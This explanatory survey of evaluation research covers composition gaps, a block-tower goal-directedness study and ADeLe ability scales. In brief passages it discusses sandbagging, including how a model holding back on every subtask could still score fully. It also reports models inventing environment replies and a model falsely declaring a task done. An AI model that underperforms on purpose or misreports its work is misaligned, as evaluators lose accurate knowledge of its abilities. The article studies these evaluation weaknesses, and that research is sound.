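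The models' gap is not mainly due to the length of the whole questions. When the researchers put the irrelevant numbers back into the common-sense questions, scores fell only moderately. The gap also nearly disappears on two older benchmarks whose steps are both of the same kind. It is under 1 point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic. On Bamboogle, where both steps require recalling a fact, the models passed both steps for 53% of the questions and got 52% of the whole questions right. Subtracting one figure from the other slightly understates the gap. Up to a fifth of the wrong answers on Bamboogle came from models that knew both facts, so the conditional gap could be as high as about 18%, which is still much lower than on AgentCoMa.

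Alazraki and colleagues think models treat the mixed questions as pure arithmetic because such questions are rare in the models' training data. In the two small models they examined, the neurons most relevant to the whole questions overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic step, but by only 3% and 10% with those for the common-sense step.

A model can also use common sense in the whole question but reason worse than it did on the separate step. In one question, a fitness app awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 athletes. When asked only which sports qualified, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B excluded basketball because a match has ten players. When asked for the number of medals, it assumed that a basketball session includes several matches, counted all four of the user's games and answered 7 instead of 3.

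### Components that neither step tests

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) calculated the conditional rate on four tasks, such as finding the capital of the country that contains a given park, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Across Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. Most of the drop occurred among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion.

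These prompts don't include a description of the task. The model sees ten examples, such as book titles paired with years, and has to infer that each year is when the author was born rather than, say, when the book was published. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it. So some of the original failures probably occurred because the model didn't infer the task. Inferring a two-step task from examples is harder than inferring either step, and testing the steps separately doesn't measure that added difficulty.

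A correct answer to the whole question doesn't prove that the model combined the steps either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate answer in the internal activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They usually found the English opposite when the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, but they almost never found the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned to go directly from film to year, in which case its success depended little on its knowledge of directors. Whether the model went through the intermediate answer or skipped it was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task.

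### Whether the model really knew the steps

A model can also pass a step that it would fail on another attempt. Suppose a model always combines two dates correctly if it has recalled them correctly. Out of 100 questions, it always recalls both dates for 50, and for the other 50 it recalls both only 60% of the time. When an evaluator tests the steps alone, the model passes both steps for 50 + 30 = 80 questions. When the evaluator then asks those 80 as whole questions, the model misrecalls a date in 40% of the 30 it recalls unreliably, so it fails 12. The measured gap is 12/80, or 15%, even though the model has no trouble combining dates.

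Asking for the same dates in several wordings removes most of this error. If the model also has to recall both dates in four more wordings, and each attempt is independent, only about 4 of the 30 shaky questions still pass. The measured gap then falls to 3%.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, make this correction on 390 questions about the dates of historical events. They count a composition failure only if the model has passed two checks. It must state each fact correctly in every paraphrase, and it must correctly answer each sub-question on its own. Then

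gap = (questions that pass both checks but get a wrong final answer) / (questions that pass both checks)

With only the sub-question check, as in earlier work, the gap was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Adding the paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed. Earlier studies may therefore have overstated the gap, but most of AgentCoMa's gap would remain after a correction of this size.

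It also leaves large differences between models that are about equally reliable on the facts. On questions that compare two events, the gap was 0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 12% for its older Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for DeepHermes 3. The samples were small, with 17 to 25 questions per model.

Yu and colleagues report much larger gaps on longer questions, but these are harder to interpret. Putting four events in order requires knowing the four dates and being able to sort them, and neither check tests sorting. Qwen3-8B failed 13 of the 14 such ranking questions for which it passed both checks. It might have failed to combine what it knows, or it might just be bad at sorting, in which case the evaluator has left out a component. Giving the model the four dates and asking it to sort them would show which explanation is right.

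Yu and colleagues ran a test in which the prompt supplied all the facts, but the facts were about made-up families, places and quantities. On one set of 33 questions, they report that the model got 97% right overall but failed 11 of the 12 questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. These figures can't both be right unless the answers were scored differently for each.

The grading is another weakness. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the answers. In a sample that deliberately included many hard cases, it accepted only 57% of the answers that a human judged correct, so they call their gaps upper bounds. In a smaller side test, one question asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct because it took place in 1961. The answer was counted as a composition failure because the answer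 key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Skills that a model learned separately

Most of these studies test an existing model, so nobody knows whether it was trained on the two steps together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) removes this uncertainty by adding the skills one at a time. The researchers froze a model's existing parameters and trained a block of 20 new input vectors for each skill, which the model processes like extra words in the prompt. When a block is placed before a string of digits, the model applies the corresponding skill, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. The researchers trained each block alongside operations the model could already perform, but never alongside another new block.

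The researchers combined two skills by putting both blocks in front of the digits. If the model has to shift 26647378 to the left and then swap pairs, it should compute 66473782 without writing it out and answer 66747328. They compared this with two calls, or separate runs of the model, where the second call applies the second skill to the first call's output. They also tested skills that edit customer-style records, such as doubling a total or abbreviating a name. Across seven combinations of model and task type, average accuracy was at most 7.6% with one call and between 88.2% and 100% with two.

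Order also matters. An earlier study had averaged its results over both orders. When the researchers repeated its test, the skills they tested reached only 12.5% to 13.6% in one order but 44.0% to 89.8% in the other, so an average would hide how poorly one order works.

Two blocks for the same operation may not be interchangeable. The researchers retrained skills next to particular partner blocks, and on two models the pairs then worked about 95% to 98% of the time. They then replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% by itself. Typical accuracy fell to 12.7% on one model and 0.5% on the other. An isolated test would have given the old and new partners similar scores, so it could not have predicted the drop.

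Abilities that a model learns in ordinary training probably fit together better, because ordinary training adjusts all the parameters at once on text that mixes many abilities, whereas these blocks were never trained together. In the same study, the blocks did combine with operations from the model's earlier training, with a median accuracy of 100% in both orders, which is evidence that this difference matters.

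The blocks are also fragile in a way that has no obvious counterpart in ordinary abilities. Inserting 20 empty positions between a block and the digits suppressed nearly every skill. Training the blocks to tolerate random material in that gap made them sturdier, but on the smallest model a second trained block still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not let them reason step by step. The result is a warning for developers who want to build libraries of separately trained skills, but it is much weaker evidence about arithmetic and common sense in a model that learned both from the same text.

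### Supplying answers to find the blockage

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that blocks a model by giving it more and more help until it succeeds. A stronger "teacher" model splits each question into steps, solves them, and writes versions of the question in which the first step, the first two steps and so on are already done.

In An and colleagues' example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. Suppose a model gets this wrong. The evaluator first tells it that Janet uses seven eggs a day, and it still fails. The evaluator then adds that nine eggs are left to sell, and the model correctly answers $18. The researchers infer that the model can do the multiplication alone but not the subtraction and multiplication together.

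They applied the method to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The method can distinguish between models that an aggregate score can't. Qwen2.5-3B and IBM's Granite 8B both scored about 32% on a benchmark of calculations with dates and times. But on a common type of scheduling question, Qwen still failed 23% of the time with all the available help, while Granite failed only 8% of the time.

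Most of the benefit comes from the information supplied. When An and colleagues replaced the supplied answers with placeholders, the models solved only about 12% of the questions that the real help had let them solve, and the rewording alone may explain those successes. The choice of teacher model also matters somewhat. With a different teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common blockages stayed the same.

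The method is less good at distinguishing a weak skill from difficulty combining skills. The help is cumulative, so the evaluator never gives the answer to a middle step alone. One type of question asks how many half-hour meetings two people could hold, given when each is free. Of the questions of this type that it had failed, Qwen2.5-7B solved 22% when given the times both people were free, and 44% when also helped to count the slots. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from skills interacting. But the same model got only 29% of the slot-counting steps right in their isolated tests, and help with counting would also improve the results of a model that was just bad at counting slots.

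They also argue that isolated tests overstate models' abilities, because skills that seem fairly well mastered alone often block whole tasks. One of their examples is arithmetic on durations, where the six models scored between 42% and 71% when tested on it alone. Models that fail this often at a skill would get stuck on many whole tasks even if they had no trouble combining skills.

Some of the isolated scores are suspiciously low, too. On grade-school word problems, the models scored 11% to 29% at extracting numbers from the text, yet they solved 78% to 94% of the problems. A model can't solve that many word problems without extracting their numbers, so the isolated test must be at fault. To show a real composition failure, an evaluator would need a step that the model reliably passes alone and a whole question that it fails until it is given that step's answer.

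### Reasoning models and separate calls

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have smaller gaps in two of these studies but not in AgentCoMa. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. The two models also differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's models differed less, with a gap of 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1.

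Yu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B fixed 23 of the 32 failures they rechecked, and its gap on ranking questions fell to 4%. Its failures evidently didn't reflect a permanent inability to sort or combine dates.

On AgentCoMa, by contrast, the gap was about as large for reasoning models as for the others. Prompting models to ask and answer their own follow-up questions only reduced it from 29 points to 27. One possible reason for the contrast is that models had less space to reason. Alazraki and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which they considered generous for two steps, while Qwen3-8B could use up to 16,000. But the questions and models also differ, so this is only a guess. A model may also have the necessary ability and not use it.

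None of the five studies reports results for the strongest models of late 2026. The agents that finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks have to combine many abilities, so they presumably have little trouble with garage tools. They could still have a gap on longer or less familiar combinations, and a small gap on two-step questions wouldn't rule that out.

Separate calls help more consistently, if somebody knows how to split the task. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers chose the skills and their order, then passed the result of the first call to the second. On AgentCoMa, the same arrangement would raise the average score from 51% to about 80%, because that is how often the models passed both steps when given them separately. It wouldn't raise the score much further, because errors within a step would remain. The score would also depend on the person or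 program that split the questions, as well as on the model.

A defender of the composition assumption could count splitting a task, keeping track of the intermediate answer and noticing which skill to use next as components too. On this view, a model that fails the whole has failed one of those, and the assumption holds. That is fair, and it may be the best description of what goes wrong. But it makes the assumption much less useful for avoiding whole-task tests, because the most direct way to test whether a model can coordinate particular skills is to give it tasks that need them together. The gap also varies too much for a standard discount to correct. It was under 1 point for two sums, 29 points for common sense and arithmetic, and nearly total for some separately trained skills.

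For a dangerous task, a large composition gap is poor evidence of safety. If a model can do every step but fails to combine them in one attempt, a person who knows the steps may be able to complete the task by prompting the model for each one separately. A developer who wants to argue that the model can't do the whole task would need to test it with that kind of help, or find a necessary step that the model fails even when tested on that step alone.

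## The block-tower study: predicting the whole from its parts

The composition gap treats each step as passed or failed, but many abilities come in degrees, such as how accurately a model estimates a length. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured the size of a model's errors on each part of a task and used them to calculate how well it should do on the whole task. If it does worse, they infer that it has abilities it isn't using. They define a model's *goal-directedness* as the extent to which it uses its abilities towards a given goal.

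### Four tasks and five subtasks

The models used text messages to interact with simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, so about two-thirds of the readings for an 8 cm block would fall between 7.2 and 8.8 cm. The models were told about the noise and that repeated measurements would help.

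Five subtasks tested the components separately:

- Height estimation: measure one block and state its height.
- Generating configurations: list every way to divide the blocks into two towers. Four blocks allow 7 divisions and five allow 15.
- Evaluating configurations: calculate the height of the lower tower in a given division.
- Selecting a configuration: pick the best division from a list that includes the heights.
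- Execution: build a given pair of towers.

The four composite tasks combined them.

| Composite task | What the model has to do | Subtasks it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Height estimation |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, name the division into two towers that makes the lower one as high as possible | Generating, evaluating, selecting |
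| Plan and execute | Work out that division and build it | The same three, plus execution |
| Combined task | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

The study deliberately made building harder by giving each action a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and each reply a 20% chance of arriving with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The execution subtask had the same disturbances, so a model's result there already reflected them.

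### From measuring errors to a predicted tower

For information gathering, Everitt and colleagues predicted the result as follows:

1. Have the model estimate the heights of single blocks, and record the error of each estimate.
2. Take the blocks from one of the model's real tower-building runs, and add to each true height an error drawn at random from that record.
3. Choose the two blocks with the largest estimates, and note the true height of the tower they make.
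4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5 cm high. The three possible towers are 18, 17 and 16 cm, so choosing at random gives 17 cm on average. In one round of the simulation, the errors might be −0.2, −0.6 and +0.7. The estimates are then 9.3, 7.9 and 8.2, so the simulated model picks the first and third blocks and builds a 17 cm tower.

The score compares the model's real towers with this prediction:

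goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Suppose a model takes five readings of a block when measuring is its only job, but one reading of each block when it has a tower to build. With five readings averaged, it would find the best pair about 98% of the time, and its towers would average 17.98 cm. With one reading it would find the best pair about 79% of the time and average 17.75 cm. Its goal-directedness is therefore

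(17.75 − 17) / (17.98 − 17) ≈ 0.77

A score of 0 means the model builds no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score of 1 means it does as well as its separate results predict, which may still fall short of the best tower. For example, a model that takes only one reading in both tests is predicted to average 17.75 cm and does, so it scores 1. A score above 1 means the subtasks underestimated the model's ability. If the model took one reading in the subtask but five when building, it would score about 1.3.

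So the formula measures whether a model is as careful in the whole task as in the parts, and a model that is equally careless in both gets a full score. Models could be careless even in the subtask, where they had no limit on readings but could stop early. In one published run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped at five readings of a single block. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task, and that a model therefore comes closer to its best on the subtask.

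The other predictions work similarly but need more steps. For cognitive effort, the simulation samples the number of divisions the model listed and chooses that many at random. It adds the model's typical calculation errors, picks the division that looks best, and then misplaces as many blocks as the model does when selecting. The simulations for the other two tasks also add building errors, and the one for the combined task starts from noisy heights.

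### What the models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps, and dropped models from tasks that the models failed to understand, which may make the weaker models look more capable than they are.

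The researchers also tried reasoning models but left them out because the models often made up the environment's replies. A model that invents readings hasn't measured anything, so its results would be weak evidence of how well it uses measurements.

No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on information gathering or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the shortfall could be chance. Several models reached it on cognitive effort, which requires no measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored very high on plan and execute, although neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless when building was the whole task, but no better than the other models at planning and building together, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

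Most of the shortfall came from measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. As a further check, they asked models to stack 15 blocks in a simulated wind that knocked the tower down partway, and then offered them the chance to stop. The models' persistence matched their goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested.

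*GDM paper*, a critique of the study posted on the web forum GreaterWrong, puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It calls the measure mostly saturated, meaning there is little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues stress that models fall short on tasks with at most five blocks. Both descriptions fit the results, but the critique is right that these tasks can no longer distinguish between strong models. One possible reason is that a model has to severely neglect measuring before its score drops far. In the worked example, cutting the readings from five to one shortens the tower by only about 2 millimetres.

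### Encouraging and discouraging a model

If a model is holding back, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions on information gathering that either told it to "really go for it" or said its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved the model's towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its predicted performance.

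This was one model on one task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested ten such messages on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. Messages that called the task pointless or hopeless reliably led to shorter answers and to lower ratings of quality and effort from another language model. Threats, promises of money and appeals to purpose had mixed effects.

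Neither result settles whether the models were holding back. A model told there is no point in trying hard may treat this as an instruction to be brief. Encouragement could similarly fail because "really go for it" doesn't mention taking more readings.

### Other explanations for the shortfall

Everitt and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that models get worse as the conversation gets longer. They led the three Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the towers. The conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task, yet the models generally built better towers, often about as good as their results on the separate subtasks predicted. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks. So length isn't the main cause of the Gemini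 models' shortfall, but the researchers didn't run this test on the GPT and Claude models.

The check also did some of the models' work, because they no longer had to decide when to measure each block and had to commit to an estimate before moving on. The improvement could mean that they had been unwilling to measure carefully, or that they were bad at organising the job unaided. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring first and then comparing ways to stack the blocks. In the three tasks with two towers, though, all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model may also know that it should measure first without knowing how many readings are enough.

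The parts might also interfere with one another. In one published run of the plan-and-execute task, a model correctly decided to leave block a on its own and stack the other two. A disturbance made it pick up the wrong block. It put that block down, then went against its plan by picking up a and stacking it on c. When it later received a passage about language models, it praised the explanation and declared the task complete. The shorter of its two towers was 5.1 cm high when 8.9 cm was possible. This looks more like losing track than a lack of effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on this task, so building inside a larger task doesn't always cause such trouble, but interference could explain why GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did so much better when building was the whole task.

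Another difficulty is that estimating a block's height requires an accurate figure, while building the tallest tower only requires knowing which two blocks are tallest. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, identified a and d as the likely tallest, and measured only those two again, three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Taking fewer readings per block is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The goal-directedness score is better evidence because it depends on the towers the model builds, and a model loses little height by not remeasuring an obviously short block.

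The prediction could also be wrong. The simulation for information gathering assumes that a model always picks the two blocks with the largest estimates, which is probably harmless with five blocks at most. The simulation for cognitive effort makes a more doubtful assumption. If a model lists 10 of the 15 ways to divide five blocks, the simulation chooses 10 at random, so it misses the best division a third of the time. A real model may think of promising divisions first. The prediction would then be too low and the goal-directedness score too high, which may partly explain why several models scored so well on this task.

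Some failures come from choosing which blocks to stack, not from measuring them. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 cm and wanted two towers of about 10 cm. It chose to stack the 8 cm block on one of the others, which gives towers of 14 and 6 cm. Leaving the 8 cm block alone would have given 8 and 12 cm. More measurements wouldn't have fixed this mistake. If the model gets such choices right in the separate tests, the mistake counts as unused ability under the formula, though it could equally be a slip.

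Everitt and colleagues argue that their assumption about short subtasks holds, because otherwise models would either be fully goal-directed or do worse only because of long conversations. This argument leaves out interference, poor organisation and mismatched subtasks as possible causes. They have good evidence that models often do worse on the whole task than their separate results predict, and that measuring too little is a large part of the reason. Their evidence for why models measure too little is much weaker. Everitt and colleagues themselves mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring early is pursuing another goal it was trained for.

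### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the block tasks on newer models, and the closest later studies test something slightly different. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents differ sharply in how much information they gather early on, and that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models spent relatively few steps on it. But without a separate test of information gathering, this kind of result can't show whether a model gathers less information than it is able to.

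In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the need to gather information by giving OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B a complete map of a grid and asking it to walk to a goal. They had found that even frontier models do badly when they can see only part of the grid, which makes it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door, but after the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A model can thus waste effort on the wrong thing even when it can do the task and isn't holding back.

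The most relevant newer evidence, *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), concerns how much models reason. It tested five reasoning models on the same problems presented alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, second in a conversation, or with another problem in a single request. On olympiad mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 24,180 reasoning tokens per problem and got 73.8% right when given each problem alone. After the Shakespeare, it used 11,876 and got 64.0% right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 82.8% to 67.0% when given two problems at once, and its reasoning per problem shrank by about 40%.

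The models mostly cut the checking they do after reaching a first answer. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when given the problem without extra text, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. So a long context and unused ability may not be competing explanations, since a long context can itself make a model stop checking early.

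Asking for maximum effort hardly changed this. After the Shakespeare, the request made gpt-oss-120b reason for about 14% longer, but its accuracy fell slightly, to 61.8%. Two other models gained three to four percentage points but didn't return to their usual accuracy. Less reasoning isn't always harmful, though. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the question came second in a conversation, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. A model that does less may just be skipping unnecessary work, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two shorter-looking blocks only once.

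In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for poor information gathering. They had five frontier models choose which chemical and biological experiments to run next. The reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning records but kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried. How strongly a model intended to explore was unrelated to two measures of how unusual its choices were, and only weakly related to a third. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but do it badly, and call this a competence gap.

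The same could be true of a model that measures each block once because it misjudges how much the noise matters. But the block-tower models measured more when measuring was their only task, so they had at least part of the skill. The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. The models in the experiment study explored again when Akke and colleagues removed the record of past results from the prompt, so they evidently could explore, but not with the record in view. An evaluator could test the block-tower models more directly by asking them, before they build anything, how many readings they would need to find the two tallest blocks. If a model answers "five of each" and then takes one, it has an ability it isn't using. If a model answers "one", it doesn't know how to deal with noise, and encouragement is unlikely to help.

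*GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could indicate sandbagging, or an evaluation that fails to bring out what a model can do. Such a score could reveal a model that holds back only on the whole task. But a model that held back equally on the parts would also lower its predicted score, and could still get a 1.

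## ADeLe and capability trees: finding the components of existing benchmarks

Everitt and colleagues designed a new test for each part of their block-building tasks. Using existing benchmarks takes less work, because models have already answered many thousands of their questions. But most of these questions require several abilities, so researchers first have to work out which abilities each one requires.

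*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It rates how much of each ability a question demands, then places models on the same scales. These ratings are more detailed than the 35 tags in *Beyond Scores*, which record only whether a question needs an ability.

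### Rating questions and models on the same scales

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

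OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following rubrics with three example questions for each level. A nineteenth number is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher, because otherwise a model could get a lower chemistry level for failing a chemistry question with very hard algebra. This left 3,785 questions for knowledge of natural science, on which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached level 4.3.

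Llama got 62% of those questions right. That score would fall if the benchmark contained more hard questions, but Llama's level would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level of demand wouldn't change.

### From a profile to a prediction

Suppose a model and a medical question have the following levels on four scales. The numbers come from an example by Zhou and colleagues, and the names are invented.

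| Ability | Model's level | Question's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Medical knowledge | 2 | 4 |
| Reading | 4 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 0 |

The model will probably fail because it has too little medical knowledge. How likely it is to fail depends on how abilities combine. Under a *compensatory* rule, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. For example, someone who can't see a friend's face clearly may still recognise the friend by voice. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the task requires every ability, so the weakest one limits performance. Even excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who never learned to operate the car.

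Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, express both rules in one framework. For each ability that the question needs, they subtract the demand from the model's level to get a margin. They combine the margins into a single number z, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (Their full model also adds a constant for each AI system, which is zero in this example.)

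- Compensatory: z is the average margin.
- Conjunctive: z is the smallest margin.

The medical question needs only two of the four abilities, with margins of −2 for medical knowledge and +3 for reading. The average margin of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success, while the smallest margin of −2 gives 12%.

The choice of rule also changes the profile an evaluator infers from a model's answers. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model reads at level 4 but doesn't know its medical level, and the model gets half of such questions right. A 50% success rate means z is 0. Under the compensatory rule, a medical margin of −3 must cancel the reading margin of +3, so the model's medical level is 1, which is almost no medical knowledge. Under the conjunctive rule, the medical margin must be 0, so the level is 4, which is a lot.

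Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can also produce anything in between:

z = −(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin))

When τ is close to 0, this is the average margin, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin. At τ = 1, the medical question gets a 21% chance. They chose τ by checking how well the method recovered the known profiles of simulated agents. But simulated agents combine abilities in whatever way their designers specify, so this check can't show which rule real models follow.

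Zhou and colleagues compared three rules on real answers, using a slightly different formula that turns each margin into a probability and then combines the probabilities. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong. The ordinary average, which is compensatory, had an AUC of 0.741. The geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down further, had 0.738, and a rule between the two had 0.757. They did not test a strict weakest-link rule. The differences are too small to strongly favor any of the three rules, and different tasks may well follow different ones.

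### How good the predictions are

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict each model's success from a question's 19 numbers, instead of choosing a rule. They compared it with a random forest given only a numerical summary of the question's wording, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

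| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of wording | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predict success no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on new benchmarks. Their probabilities are also closer to actual success rates there, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two.

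Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUC does not measure the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, was only 0.71 on new benchmarks.

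Good predictions don't show that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that single rating gave an AUC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. Bloom's levels did worse, with an AUC of 0.66 on familiar tasks. Six of the 19 numbers gave 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as good as all 19. The detailed ratings therefore improve on a single difficulty rating, but a few scales provide most of the improvement.

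Some of the predictive power has little to do with abilities. Predictions using only how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess reached an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. For example, ten simple sums marked as one question are harder than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic.

### What benchmarks test

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Zhou and colleagues found two common problems. Some benchmarks depend heavily on abilities they aren't meant to measure. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable competence in several other areas. Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. TimeQA and TempReason are meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions require similar amounts of it, so they reveal little about how far a model's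 ability extends.

Differences in difficulty between test problems help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. Zhou and colleagues describe a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that gets nearly every question right on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. On the olympiad-style benchmark OlymMATH, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Many of the easy problems demand reasoning at level 3, while most of the hard ones demand level 4. The model's level lies in that range, where its curve is steepest, so a small increase in demand causes a large drop in its score. Someone could cite GSM8K as evidence that the model reasons well, or the hard half of OlymMATH as evidence that it can't.

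The RIMO benchmark has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Models did worse on the proofs, and the RIMO paper attributes this to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, though, the proofs mainly demand more skill in expressing an argument. The two sets are also graded differently, so the lower scores could also come from difficulty expressing arguments or from the grading.

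An extra demand undermines a benchmark mainly when it is close to or above a model's level. Almost every written question requires some reading, but this hardly matters if all the models read far better than the question requires. A reasoning benchmark that also requires chemistry could be a fair test of reasoning for a model that knows the chemistry well, but mostly a test of chemistry for one that doesn't.

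### Newer models and workplace tasks

Microsoft reports that GPT-5, like o1, improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users mean, although its performance still declines as demands rise. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales to have no upper limit, but very few of their questions reach level 5. When they fit the curves, they assume that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real data. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, its level depends largely on the assumption. This probably applies to the best models of late 2026, since o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose harder questions and a second rubric for levels 5 to 10.

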